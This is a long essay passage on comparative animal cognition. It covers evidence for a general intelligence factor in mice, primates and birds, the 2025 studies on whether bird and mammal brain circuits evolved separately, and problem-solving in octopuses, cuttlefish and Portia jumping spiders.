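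Ability i stops growing when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, where xᵢ is its level, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it. Suppose reading and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.5. A child whose limits are both 10 ends up with 20 in each. A second child, with a limit of 16 in reading and 10 in reasoning, ends up with 28 in reading and 24 in reasoning. The second child reasons better only because of an advantage in reading. If the two limits are independent and vary equally across a population, the final abilities will correlate at 0.8.

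Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published the third theory, process overlap, in 2016. They argue that most tests require a few of the same control processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to the type of task. The control processes are bottlenecks, so someone who loses track halfway through a spatial puzzle will fail it however good their spatial ability is. In Thomson's model, by contrast, strength in some elements makes up for weakness in others. Burkart and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between g and working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. This fits process overlap well, but it would also fit a single general ability on which working memory depends.

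Biological evidence hasn't settled the matter either. General scores are partly heritable and correlate with brain size, but Burkart and colleagues conclude that g seems to be a property of the whole brain rather than one part. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, point out that a general factor could appear even if the mind were made entirely of specialised parts. If some basic property of nerve tissue varied between individuals, all the parts would work a little better in some individuals than in others.

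### Mice, monkeys and chimpanzees

Researchers looked for a general factor in rats and mice as early as the 1930s, but most of the work dates from the late 1990s or later. Burkart and colleagues write g for a factor found among members of one species and G for a factor found by comparing species. The two need separate evidence because either could exist without the other.

The best evidence for g comes from laboratory mice. Their standard battery has five tasks: learning to fear a signal, learning to avoid something unpleasant, finding the way through a maze, telling smells apart and navigating in a pool of water. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave these tasks to 56 mice, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation. One factor also accounted for 38% in a later study of 241 mice. When 78 of these mice took two more spatial tasks, a separate spatial factor also appeared, much like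 one of Carroll's broad abilities. Another laboratory's study of 60 mice was one exception. The first component accounted for only 19.4% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that there was no general factor.

Matzel's group gave 43 mice a further 21 tests of things like grip strength, balance and reactions to stress, to check whether some mice did well at everything because they were calm or strong swimmers. Mice that explored more had higher general scores, but fear and physical fitness didn't account for the factor. In other studies, the general score predicted how efficiently mice searched a complex maze and how well they worked out the meaning of a new item by elimination. Training the mice's working memory raised their general scores. These results are more informative than further positive correlations would be, because they link the factor to something that looks like reasoning.

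Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) object in *A Modular Mind?* that the tasks in mouse batteries are nearly all spatial, so we should expect them to correlate. This is a fair criticism of some studies, including one that used five different water mazes, but it is less convincing against the standard battery, which includes tasks involving smells and fear. Still, all five tasks in that battery require a mouse to associate one thing with another, and a factor for that kind of learning would be much narrower than general intelligence.

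Banerjee and colleagues tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks. In the A-not-B task, for example, an experimenter hides food behind one barrier five times and then, in full view, behind another. The monkey has to resist going back to the first barrier. Every task loaded positively on a single factor, but the loadings ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54. The factor therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation (the average of the squared loadings), compared with 40% or more in people. The monkeys' general scores correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task 64.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

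The evidence on chimpanzees conflicts. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children a battery of physical and social problems. Fitting the scores took two factors for the chimpanzees and three for the children. William Hopkins and colleagues later gave 99 chimpanzees a slightly shorter version and did find a general factor, which was about 53% heritable and was still there when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Human test scores almost always yield a general factor, so if the first study didn't find one in children, its battery may have been a poor instrument for finding one in chimpanzees.

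### Animals in the wild

Most studies of wild birds have reported a general factor. In an early study of Australian magpies, one component accounted for 64.6% of the variation on four tasks. None of those tasks was social, so Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) included a social task in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*. The magpies had to learn which shade of a colour meant food, remember which of eight wells held food, choose the larger of two amounts of cheese, and find cheese after watching a person hide it.

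For the 36 birds that finished all four tasks, the first component accounted for 41% of the variance. The watching task loaded weakly on it and dominated a second component. Blackburn and colleagues tentatively conclude that magpies have separate physical and social abilities. This is doubtful because scores on the watching and memory tasks correlated at only 0.08, though both tasks involved finding food in one of eight wells. None of the six correlations between tasks was statistically significant, and on the first two days of the memory test the birds' searches were no better than random. The scores may depend too much on luck to show which abilities are related.

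Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, found no general factor in 143 wild mice. They tested attention, problem-solving, learning and self-control, mostly at the animals' own nests, and no two tasks correlated significantly. Mice that quickly learned to escape from a box survived longer, as did those that quickly learned to go around a transparent barrier, but a general score did not predict survival.

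People with higher general scores tend to be healthier and live longer. The results for animals are mixed. In one species of bowerbird, males with higher general scores had more success in mating, but in another species they didn't. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of wild birds, found that those with higher general scores raised fewer young.

### Why 40% can mean very little

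Many of these studies compare their figure with the 40% typical of people, which is misleading because the first principal component's share of the variation depends on the number of tasks. Even if four tasks are completely unrelated, the component accounts for at least a quarter of the variation, since each task contributes a quarter. With six tasks the minimum is a sixth.

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | First component | Minimum possible |
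|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory mice (2003) | 56 | 5 | 38% | 20% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 17% |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 6 | 44% | 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 17% |
| Magpies (2024) | 36 | 4 | 41% | 25% |
| Striped mice | up to 143 | 6 | 20% | 17% |

The figures for magpies and striped mice come from Blackburn and colleagues and Rochais and colleagues, and the rest from Burkart and colleagues. Chance correlations in a small sample raise the share well above the minimum, so the results for 11 bowerbirds and 16 robins are weak evidence. The macaques ranged from young adults to animals aged 29 and over, and their general scores fell with age. If ageing harms every ability, a group of mixed ages will show a general factor for that reason alone.

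Correlations between tasks are easier to compare. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 of them from animal studies and found an average of 0.185, which they consider fairly weak support for general intelligence. When k tasks all correlate at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k of the variation. With four tasks and a correlation of 0.185, that is (1 + 3 × 0.185)/4, or 39%. So an animal study can match the human figure with correlations lower than test designers would want in a test for people. Twelve tasks would have to correlate at about 0.35 to reach 40%.

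### Animals that don't repeat their scores

A low correlation between two tasks may mean that they require unrelated abilities, or that one or both measure an ability badly. Giving animals two versions of the same task helps to tell which. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, did this with 31 young pheasants they had raised in identical conditions. The birds learned that a mealworm was under a green marker and not a blue one, and later that it was under a yellow marker and not a pink one. Scores on the two versions correlated at −0.07. After the birds had learned each version, the experimenters switched which colour hid the mealworm, and scores on the two switched versions correlated at 0.13.

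The pheasants did learn, improving on every task that had repeated trials. But a bird that learned quickly with one pair of colours was no more likely than any other to learn quickly with the next. Mood, hunger or a preference for yellow may have mattered more than any lasting ability.

Unreliable test scores make correlations look weaker than they are. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where reliability is how well a test correlates with a repeat of itself. If both reliabilities are 0.2, a true correlation of 0.9 will look like 0.18. Poirier and colleagues' average of 0.185 could therefore come from a weak general factor and reliable tests, or from a strong general factor and very unreliable tests. Anyone who says that animals lack a general factor has to rule out the second possibility, and few studies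 repeat enough tasks to do so.

The pheasant study also shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. With all nine tasks in the analysis, the first factor was no stronger than chance would produce. Van Horik and colleagues then tried every possible set of six. In 14 of the 84 sets, a significant factor accounted for about 29 to 36% of the variation, similar to published studies of other birds. A team that happened to choose one of those sets could have reported a general factor in pheasants.

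### Comparing species

An average over many animals is less noisy than one animal's score, so a general factor might be easier to find between species than within them. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined published experiments on 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species). Banerjee and colleagues report that a single score for each genus correctly predicted which of two genera would do better in 85% of comparisons. Amici and colleagues instead report that the score explained 85% of the variation, which would be a stronger result. The rate of correct predictions for individual tamarins was 64.5%, so primate genera seem to differ in general ability much more than tamarins differ from each other.

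Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, counted published reports of five kinds of behavior in 62 primate species: inventing something new, learning from others, using tools, deceiving others, and extracting hidden food such as nuts or termites. One component accounted for over 65% of the variation, and species that scored high on it also tended to do well in the experiments that Deaner and colleagues had combined. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, adds that diet and group size formed a separate component, so the main one doesn't simply reflect a species' way of life.

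Reports are a rough measure, because scientists watch some species far more than others. After correcting for this, chimpanzees and orangutans are still far ahead. But by Lefebvre's count, three genera account for 96% of the recorded cases of tool use, and chimpanzees alone account for 60% of the innovations. A component based on such lopsided data mostly separates apes and capuchins, which do many clever things, from other primates, which do few, and it is little help in ranking the rest. Great apes also inherited much of their ability from a common ancestor, so the ape species aren't independent evidence that these skills go together.

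Here too, the result depends on which behaviors are included. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) covers similar ground but also counts behaviors such as caring for other animals' young. Innovation, tool use, social learning and deception again fell on one component, which accounted for 52% of the variation, while cooperation in raising young fell on a second, which accounted for 24%.

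Amici and colleagues used results from 99 animals rather than relying on other people's reports. The animals came from seven species, four of great apes and three of monkeys, and the 17 tasks had comparable procedures. The tasks covered self-control, memory, following hidden food as its container moved, and choosing the cloth or string that was attached to a reward. The statistical model separated a species' overall advantage from its particular strengths and weaknesses.

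A species' overall advantage and its particular strengths each accounted for 17% of the variation. Differences between individuals of the same species accounted for less than 4%, and most of the rest was noise, as one might expect with only one to three trials on some tasks. When Amici and colleagues used species averages, the overall advantage rose to 24% and the particular strengths to 32%.

In these seven species, a single ranking accounts for half or a little less of the systematic difference between them. Spider monkeys were better than all the others at choosing the attached reward, and orangutans stood out in self-control, so neither species was better than the other at everything. The apes as a group did not outperform the monkeys on every task. Amici and colleagues suggest that apes have looked generally superior partly because complicated tasks require several skills at once, and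 apes are likely to be strong in at least one of them.

The same task can relate differently to other tests in different groups of animals. A-not-B, the test with the two barriers, had the highest loading of any test in tamarins. In *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* (2022), scores on three other tests of self-control, memory and learning tended to vary together, but A-not-B scores did not follow the same pattern.

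### Burkart's case and its critics

Burkart and colleagues argue from this evidence that general intelligence exists in rodents and probably in other primates, and they try to explain how it could have evolved. A specialised skill, like a food-storing bird's memory for places, works quickly and reliably. General learning is slow, needs brain tissue that uses a lot of energy, and can lead an animal to learn useless things. They suggest that young animals reduce these problems by learning from their elders. A young orangutan that is wary of anything it hasn't seen its mother handle wastes less time on things that don't matter, so it makes better use of its capacity to learn.

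They describe the mind as a mixture of two kinds of fast, automatic skill, and don't claim that general intelligence replaces specialised skills. Some skills are inborn and much the same in every member of a species, such as a kitten's pounce at small moving objects. Others are learned with effort and become automatic through practice, as algebra does for some people. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. An observer who sees only the finished skill could easily mistake a learned skill for an inborn one.

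Arden and Zietsch (2017), in one of the replies published with the article, put their main objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. They also questioned ranking species by cognitive ability. Thomson's model supports their main objection, since it produces all-positive correlations without any general ability. Burkart and colleagues partly agree. They say that a factor needs independent confirmation, such as evidence that it predicts reasoning, before anyone calls it general intelligence. Studies of mice have begun to provide such confirmation, but Burkart and colleagues say that this work has barely started in primates and birds.

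### Two species, two scales

Even if mice turn out to have a general ability as real as the one in people, that wouldn't put mice and people on the same scale, because correlations don't depend on average scores. If every mouse in a colony scored ten points more on every test, all the correlations would stay the same, and so would the factor and each mouse's position on it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) warns that ability scores estimated from one population are relative to that population, so they can't properly be compared with scores from another, even when both took the same tests.

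A factor from comparing species ranks those species only on the tasks they took, and adding a species with an unusual profile could change the factor itself. Honeybees also show positive correlations between tasks, according to a study that Amici and colleagues cite. But ranking a bee among bees and a person among people doesn't show how the bee compares with the person.

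## Whether birds and mammals evolved complex brains separately, 1969 to 2025

Biologists have compared brains, especially those of birds and mammals, to learn whether two species acquired their abilities separately, because test scores can't show this. The last common ancestor of the two groups was a lizardlike animal that lived about 320 million years ago, and no trace of its brain survives.

Early in the twentieth century, most neuroanatomists thought birds acted mainly by reflex. Mammals have a neocortex, an outer sheet of brain tissue with six layers of neurons, and anatomists believed that learning and reasoning took place there. Birds have clusters of neurons instead of layers. On this view, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, a bird could never learn what a mammal learns easily.

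Studies of behavior overturned that belief. Crows use tools, chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds, and an African grey parrot named Alex could count and identify objects. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested scrub jays, which prefer fresh wax worms to peanuts. Each jay hid one food in one part of a tray and, 120 hours later, the other food in another part. Four hours after that, it could search for both. Jays that had learned that worms rot searched mainly for worms if they had hidden them 4 hours earlier, and mainly for peanuts if they had hidden the worms 124 hours earlier. The experimenters removed the food before the search, so smell couldn't guide the birds.

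A reflex would have sent the jays to the same food every time. Barton and Barrett (2025) point out in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that such results fit a memory of what the bird hid, where and when, but can't rule out other explanations. For example, a jay might simply avoid worms when its memory of hiding them has faded, though it would still have had to learn that rule.

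### Karten's circuits and Puelles's embryos

All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals it is mostly neocortex, and in birds it is mostly the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a thick mass of neuron clusters. A smaller structure, the hyperpallium, lies above the bird DVR. Neither structure has layers. Lizards also have a DVR, along with a thin layered cortex.

In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the connections between neurons in pigeons. Sensory signals reach the pallium through the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. In the mammalian neocortex, one set of neurons receives these signals, a second integrates them, and a third sends the results to other parts of the brain. Karten found similar circuits in the pigeons' DVR, with the neurons grouped in clusters rather than layers. In an influential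 1969 paper, he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor.

A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos and concluded instead that the neocortex and the DVR must have evolved separately, because they develop from different parts of the embryo's pallium. The neocortex grows from the top, while most of the DVR grows from lower down. In mammals, that lower part produces much of the amygdala, a region important for emotion, and areas that process smell. In his view, the bird's closest counterpart to the neocortex is the hyperpallium, which also grows from the top.

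Karten and Puelles were both right about the anatomy, but they disagreed about which kind of similarity shows inheritance. Karten's inference fails if similar wiring can evolve twice because it works well, and Puelles's fails if an inherited circuit can come to develop from a different part of the embryo. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (Suzuki and Hirata, 2014) describes chicken neurons that use counterparts of the genes that mark particular layers of the neocortex. This seems to favour Karten, but gene activity didn't settle the matter, because two lineages could also have put the same ancient genes to use separately.

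### When and where neurons form

In February 2025 the journal *Science* published three papers on the question. One was *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025), from the group of Fernando García-Moreno, a neurobiologist in Spain. The group reasoned that if birds and mammals had inherited the same circuit, its neurons should form in the same places and in the same order in both.

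To find the order, they injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their new DNA. Neurons that formed around the time of the injection kept the label, so the researchers could later see where they had settled. They injected chicks on the fourth, sixth or eighth day of incubation, did much the same with geckos, and compared the results with the known sequence in mice:

| Structure | Part of the embryo's pallium | First neurons of the circuit to form |
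|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Top | Output |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Top | Output |
| Chick hyperpallium | Top | No fixed order |
| Gecko DVR | Lower | Input |
| Chick DVR | Lower | Input |

The integrating neurons form last in mice but at an intermediate stage in the chick DVR, where the last neurons to form near the visual circuit aren't part of it. In the chick hyperpallium, neurons formed on the sixth and eighth days settle in all three parts of the circuit, so when a neuron forms doesn't determine its function.

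The group also measured gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early, and grouped the cells by similarity. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, mostly separated by species. In four of their six clusters, more than 85% of the cells came from one species. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, formed four clusters, none with more than 85% of its cells from one species.

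Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately. They assume that homologous circuits must develop in similar ways, and they point to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain whose neurons form in the same order in several species of reptiles, birds and mammals. But their gecko results cast doubt on this assumption. The gecko's dorsal cortex and the chick's hyperpallium grow from the same part of the embryo, yet only the gecko's neurons form in the same order as the mouse's. If both structures came from one structure in a common ancestor, the order must have changed in at least one lineage, so a different order can't by itself prove a separate origin. However, the gecko results come from only eight embryos, too few for statistical tests. The group acknowledges that its methods cannot definitively rule out homology.

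### Similar circuits, different cells

The second paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), is an atlas of the cells in the chicken pallium. The team measured gene activity in 91,829 cells from adult birds and 142,429 from embryos at eight stages, then looked for matching cells in mice, lizards and turtles.

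Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons had clear counterparts in mice. So did many of the excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the pallium important for memory. Elsewhere the excitatory neurons had diverged, and they often resembled mouse neurons with different functions. The neurons that receive sensory signals in the DVR were most like mouse neurons that process smell, whereas Karten's theory would match them with the input layer of the neocortex. Some neurons in the mesopallium, a part of the DVR that integrates signals, resemble cells deep in the neocortex. Some of those deep cells send signals to the thalamus, which the mesopallium mostly doesn't do. Bastienne Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that the same circuits can be built from different cell types.

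The atlas also showed convergence within a single brain. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, which is part of the DVR, grow from different parts of the embryo, and two days before hatching most of their neurons are still distinct. In adults, several types of neuron are practically indistinguishable between the two regions. Zaremba and colleagues compared which stretches of DNA the cells keep open for use. They found 12,595 stretches that differed among cell types, but none that differed between matching neurons from the two regions. They suggest that the increase in sensory signals after hatching completes the convergence.

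This makes both older arguments less secure. Adult neurons can become alike without a common origin, so Karten's kind of evidence can mislead. Neurons from different parts of the embryo can also end up as the same type, so a cell's place of origin is weaker evidence of its final identity than Puelles's approach implies. The boundaries between those parts may also be less sharp than his theory requires. Zaremba and colleagues found that two supposedly separate zones of the bird's pallium form one continuous region at the back. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, another study of the pallium, describes the number of divisions as long debated.

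### A code that mice and chickens share

The third paper compares enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch on genes in particular kinds of cell. Two species' enhancers may have quite different sequences overall but still share the short patterns where gene-controlling proteins attach. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict from a DNA sequence which type of brain cell would use it. They trained two networks on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data.

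The team then gave chicken sequences to the mouse and human networks. If a network trained only on mice can assign a chicken sequence to the right kind of cell, the two species probably use a similar code. The networks did this well for inhibitory neurons and the brain's supporting cells, whose types matched almost one to one across species. Excitatory neurons shared a code as a broad class, but most individual types resembled several types in the other species.

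The strongest matches among excitatory neurons fitted neither older theory. One group of neurons in the mesopallium matched neurons deep in the neocortex, although its connections are more like those of the upper layers. Neurons of the nidopallium and hyperpallium matched those in the upper layers of the neocortex and in an area that processes smell, although the nidopallium and the neocortex develop from different parts of the embryo.

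Hecker and colleagues tested two of these predictions by putting chicken enhancers into mouse brains, each attached to a gene for a glowing protein. One enhancer lit up neurons in the upper layers and the smell area, as predicted. The other lit up the deep layers only faintly but the hippocampus and thalamus strongly, and the strong glow may have been a side effect of the virus that carried the enhancer. A chicken enhancer can therefore work in the corresponding cells of a mouse after 320 million years of separate evolution. Hecker and colleagues infer that cells in the common ancestor already used codes like these, and that birds and mammals later modified them or reused them in different cells.

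### Why experts still disagree

All three papers find that inhibitory neurons changed little while excitatory neurons diverged. The papers aren't wholly independent, because García-Moreno helped to supervise two of them and the third shares an author with the atlas.

Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings better reflected Karten's ideas. García-Moreno said that both were right. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different features. The pallium, its inhibitory neurons and parts of the regulatory code look inherited, while many excitatory neurons and the circuits they form look new. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different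 developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of García-Moreno's co-authors, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which are also new uses of an inherited limb.

Researchers also disagree about the ancestor. Nobody has described the three-part circuit in amphibians, whose lineage split off before reptiles and mammals diverged. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuit arose separately in different lineages. Hecker and colleagues discuss the absence from amphibians of neurons like those in the neocortex, and infer that such neurons first appeared in the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals. The amphibian evidence fits both views, because amphibians would lack the circuit whether it arose once after they split off or twice later.

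Even if Karten is right that the circuits in birds and mammals come from a common ancestor, crows and apes need not have inherited their intelligence from it. The three papers examined chickens and mice, and the circuits in question process sensory signals. Ring doves and lemurs fail hidden-food tests that crows, parrots and apes pass, so the simplest explanation is that the ability to pass them arose separately within birds and within primates.

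### Counting neurons

Crows and parrots manage this with brains of 1 to 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams (Güntürkün 2024, *Why birds are smart*). They can do so partly because their neurons are packed more tightly. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues estimated the number of neurons in the brains of 28 bird species by breaking the tissue down into a liquid of loose cell nuclei and counting a sample. A blue-and-yellow macaw had about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium. A rhesus macaque has about 1.7 billion in its cortex, though its whole brain weighs roughly four times as much.

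Comparing brains by neuron count is fairer than comparing them by weight, but Barton and Barrett think a single scale based on neuron counts would mislead. They compare it to judging engines by their size or number of cylinders, which may predict acceleration but explains little about how an engine works, and is even less use for comparing cars with aircraft. They add that acceleration is a real, measurable property, whereas intelligence is an abstraction that people have modelled on themselves. Researchers ask whether crows are "feathered apes", for example, but never whether humans are like crows.

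Part of their objection is about which neurons to count. Researchers usually count those in the pallium or neocortex, but in apes the cerebellum expanded rapidly relative to the neocortex. There is also no clear line between seeing and thinking. The macaque's first visual area is 51% the size of the human one, while its later visual areas are 14% the size of the human ones. Those later areas also contribute to attention, working memory and handling numbers, so their growth in humans could count as better vision or better thinking.

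Barton and Barrett extend the argument to the body. Human infants who fail the A-not-B test, which uses two hiding places, can pass it with weights on their arms or when standing instead of sitting, even though their number of neurons is the same. Macphail would have called posture a contextual variable and tried to remove its influence, but Barton and Barrett regard the body as part of how an animal thinks.

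Their argument shows that neuron count alone can't explain intelligence. It does less to weaken the modest claim that, among animals with similarly organised brains, those with more neurons tend to do better. Güntürkün lists four features that complex cognition may require. Only the first concerns neuron count, and it calls for a large number of associative neurons, which combine information from different sources. The others are an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of the chemical messenger dopamine to the associative areas, and patterns of activity that support working memory. Barton and Barrett would object to the first feature because they doubt that anyone can separate associative regions from sensory ones.

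### What limited the options

Birds show that complex cognition doesn't require six layers, a particular set of excitatory neurons or one order of growth, so at that level of detail there is more than one route to advanced cognition. But Güntürkün argues that his four features evolved separately in birds and mammals and may be hard to replace. The sensory circuits of both groups also ended up with the same division of labour between input, integrating and output neurons. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates.

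Rueda-Alaña and colleagues looked for such a limit with a simulation. They built randomly connected networks of 4,000 neurons for the mouse and 8,000 for the chick, adding neurons at the times observed in each animal. With suitable connection strengths, both networks developed similar spontaneous activity. They suggest that similar demands shaped the two circuits. The simulation shows that adding neurons in different sequences can lead to similar activity, but not that evolution had to produce this result.

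The limit may instead come from what birds and mammals both inherited: a pallium, a thalamus that supplies it with signals, and much the same inhibitory neurons. From that starting point, a three-part circuit may have been the easiest to evolve, even if other designs would support thinking just as well. An intelligent animal without a pallium, such as an octopus, should have a similar circuit if the demands of thinking set the limit, but need not if the limit comes from what birds and mammals inherited.

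## Octopuses, jumping spiders and the different ways clever animals grow up

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are cephalopods, a group of molluscs, and are much more closely related to snails and clams than to any vertebrate. According to Hoffmann's *Fighting human hubris* (2023), the last ancestor that octopuses shared with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was something like a small, flattened worm. Any problem-solving ability that octopuses share with crows or apes therefore almost certainly evolved separately.

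An octopus has about 500 million neurons. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) describes its brain as a cluster of lobes in which the cell bodies surround a core of connections, the usual arrangement in invertebrates. The vertical lobe is important for learning and memory, and anatomists have compared it to parts of the mammalian cortex and to the nidopallium of birds. But a shared role in learning doesn't show that the vertical lobe has the same three-part circuit as the sensory areas of birds and mammals.

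### How far the arms act alone

Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. In *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, Sivitilli, Smith and Gire (2022) report about 350 million neurons in the arms and 170 million in the brain and the optic lobes behind the eyes. Each arm has 200 to 300 suckers. At each sucker, the arm's nerve cord thickens into a ganglion, a cluster of about 130,000 neurons.

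Relatively few nerve fibres connect an octopus's arms to its brain. The suckers contain some 18 million sensory neurons, but only about 140,000 fibres carry signals from the arms to the brain. About 32,000 fibres carry commands back to the arms' roughly three million motor neurons, or one fibre for every 94 neurons. The brain can hardly direct each muscle separately with so few. It seems to choose a general action, such as reaching, fetching or pushing something away, and leave the details to the arm.

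Severed octopus arms still reach, probe, grip and recoil from unpleasant things, and move much as attached arms do. When one sucker touches something, its neighbours bend towards it, then their neighbours do the same, so an arm can close around a crab without a command from the brain. Experiments on the brain also suggest that it controls the arms only loosely. According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, experimenters who electrically stimulated the highest motor centres made several arms move in the same way but could not move a single chosen arm.

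Severed arms show what an arm can do without the brain, but not how much the brain controls an attached arm. In one experiment that Hoffmann describes, octopuses had to guide an arm through a transparent maze to reach food. The route went out of the water, so the arm's chemical sensors couldn't help and the octopuses had to use their eyes. Most succeeded, so the brain can steer an arm when necessary. Sivitilli and colleagues also cite evidence that octopuses can learn which way to send an arm without seeing it.

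In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, octopuses searched inside a dome with three to five arms at once while the others held on to the outside. The searching arms made general sweeping movements that looked stereotyped, which suggests that they may need little or no central control.

This architecture may explain why octopuses, which get better at opening jars with practice, failed in one set of experiments to learn to tell objects apart by weight. Information about how hard the muscles are working seems to stay mostly in the arms. A person who can open a jar can also tell whether it is full, so someone judging octopuses by human standards would not expect this failure.

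### Experiments and aquarium stories

Many of the best-known examples of cephalopod intelligence are anecdotes. Octopuses in several aquariums have reportedly put out bright lights by squirting water at them. In The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self control like chimps and crows*, Cambridge psychologist Alexandra Schnell describes a cuttlefish named Franklin who liked to squirt her, but not in the evening, when she brought dinner. Without a count of all the squirts, including those aimed at nothing, it is hard to tell whether the animals planned these acts or they were coincidences. Still, Franklin's restraint gave Schnell the idea for an experiment.

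*Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell et al., 2021) tested whether cuttlefish would wait for better food. One clear chamber held a piece of king prawn, which the animal could eat immediately. Another held a live grass shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer, but the animal could have it only if it waited and left the prawn alone. The wait started at ten seconds and increased in ten-second steps. Two cuttlefish refused to take part. The other six all waited, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. In a control condition, described in Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*, the shrimp was visible but never available, and the cuttlefish did not wait, so the sight of a shrimp alone hadn't put them off the prawn.

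The same cuttlefish learned that one of two markers, dark grey or white, meant food, and then that the other one did instead. Those that learned both lessons fastest also waited longest. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* describes this as a link between self-control and intelligence. But with six animals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A calm animal might also do well at both tasks without being cleverer. This is too little evidence to establish a general factor of intelligence in cuttlefish.

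A larger experiment, *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, found that cuttlefish can also learn to choose less food. A group of 39 preferred two shrimps to one. Another 21 first chose between one shrimp and none, six times in a row, and received a tiny extra shrimp for choosing the one. Afterwards they preferred one shrimp to two, but an hour later they had no significant preference. The behavior was flexible, but it probably got them less food, so flexibility doesn't always show good judgement.

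Cuttlefish can also keep track of what food appears where and when. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* describes a test much like the one with scrub jays and wax worms. Less preferred prey was available again in one place after one hour, and preferred prey was available again in another place only after three hours. Old cuttlefish still remembered which prey would be available in each place, and when.

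Experts disagree more about how octopuses open jars. Amodio and colleagues, citing work from 1990, think that simple trial and error can't explain how octopuses take off lids to reach food. Hoffmann cites the same work but points out that the experiment worked only with animals that had experience opening containers, and describes octopuses as rather slow learners.

The veined octopus presents a similar problem. It carries two halves of a coconut shell across the sea floor and later assembles them into a shelter. This looks like planning, because the shells are awkward to carry and give no protection on the way, but the octopus may carry them only because it associates coconut shells with having escaped a predator. Amodio and colleagues raise this possibility and call for controlled experiments to rule it out.

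### Portia's detours

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by entering their webs and plucking the threads to imitate a trapped insect. A *Portia* brain would fit on a pinhead. Nobody has counted its neurons, but estimates for much larger spiders are in the tens of thousands, fewer than an octopus has behind a single sucker.

Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, describe an experiment in which *Portia* has to walk away from its prey to reach it. The spider starts on top of a tower, from which it can see two boxes, one containing lures made from dead prey spiders and the other containing pieces of leaf of about the same size. Each box has its own walkway. Water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounds the apparatus, so the spider has to climb down the tower, cross a platform and find the start of the right walkway. Once the spider has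 left the top of the tower, the experimenter removes the lures and the pieces of leaf.

Of the 266 spiders that chose a walkway, 251 (94%) chose the right one. Each had only one trial and had never seen the apparatus, so they couldn't have learned the answer by trial and error. The experimenters also chose the prey's position at random, so an inborn habit of turning one way can't explain the result. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a similar test of 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, in which every species did better than chance.

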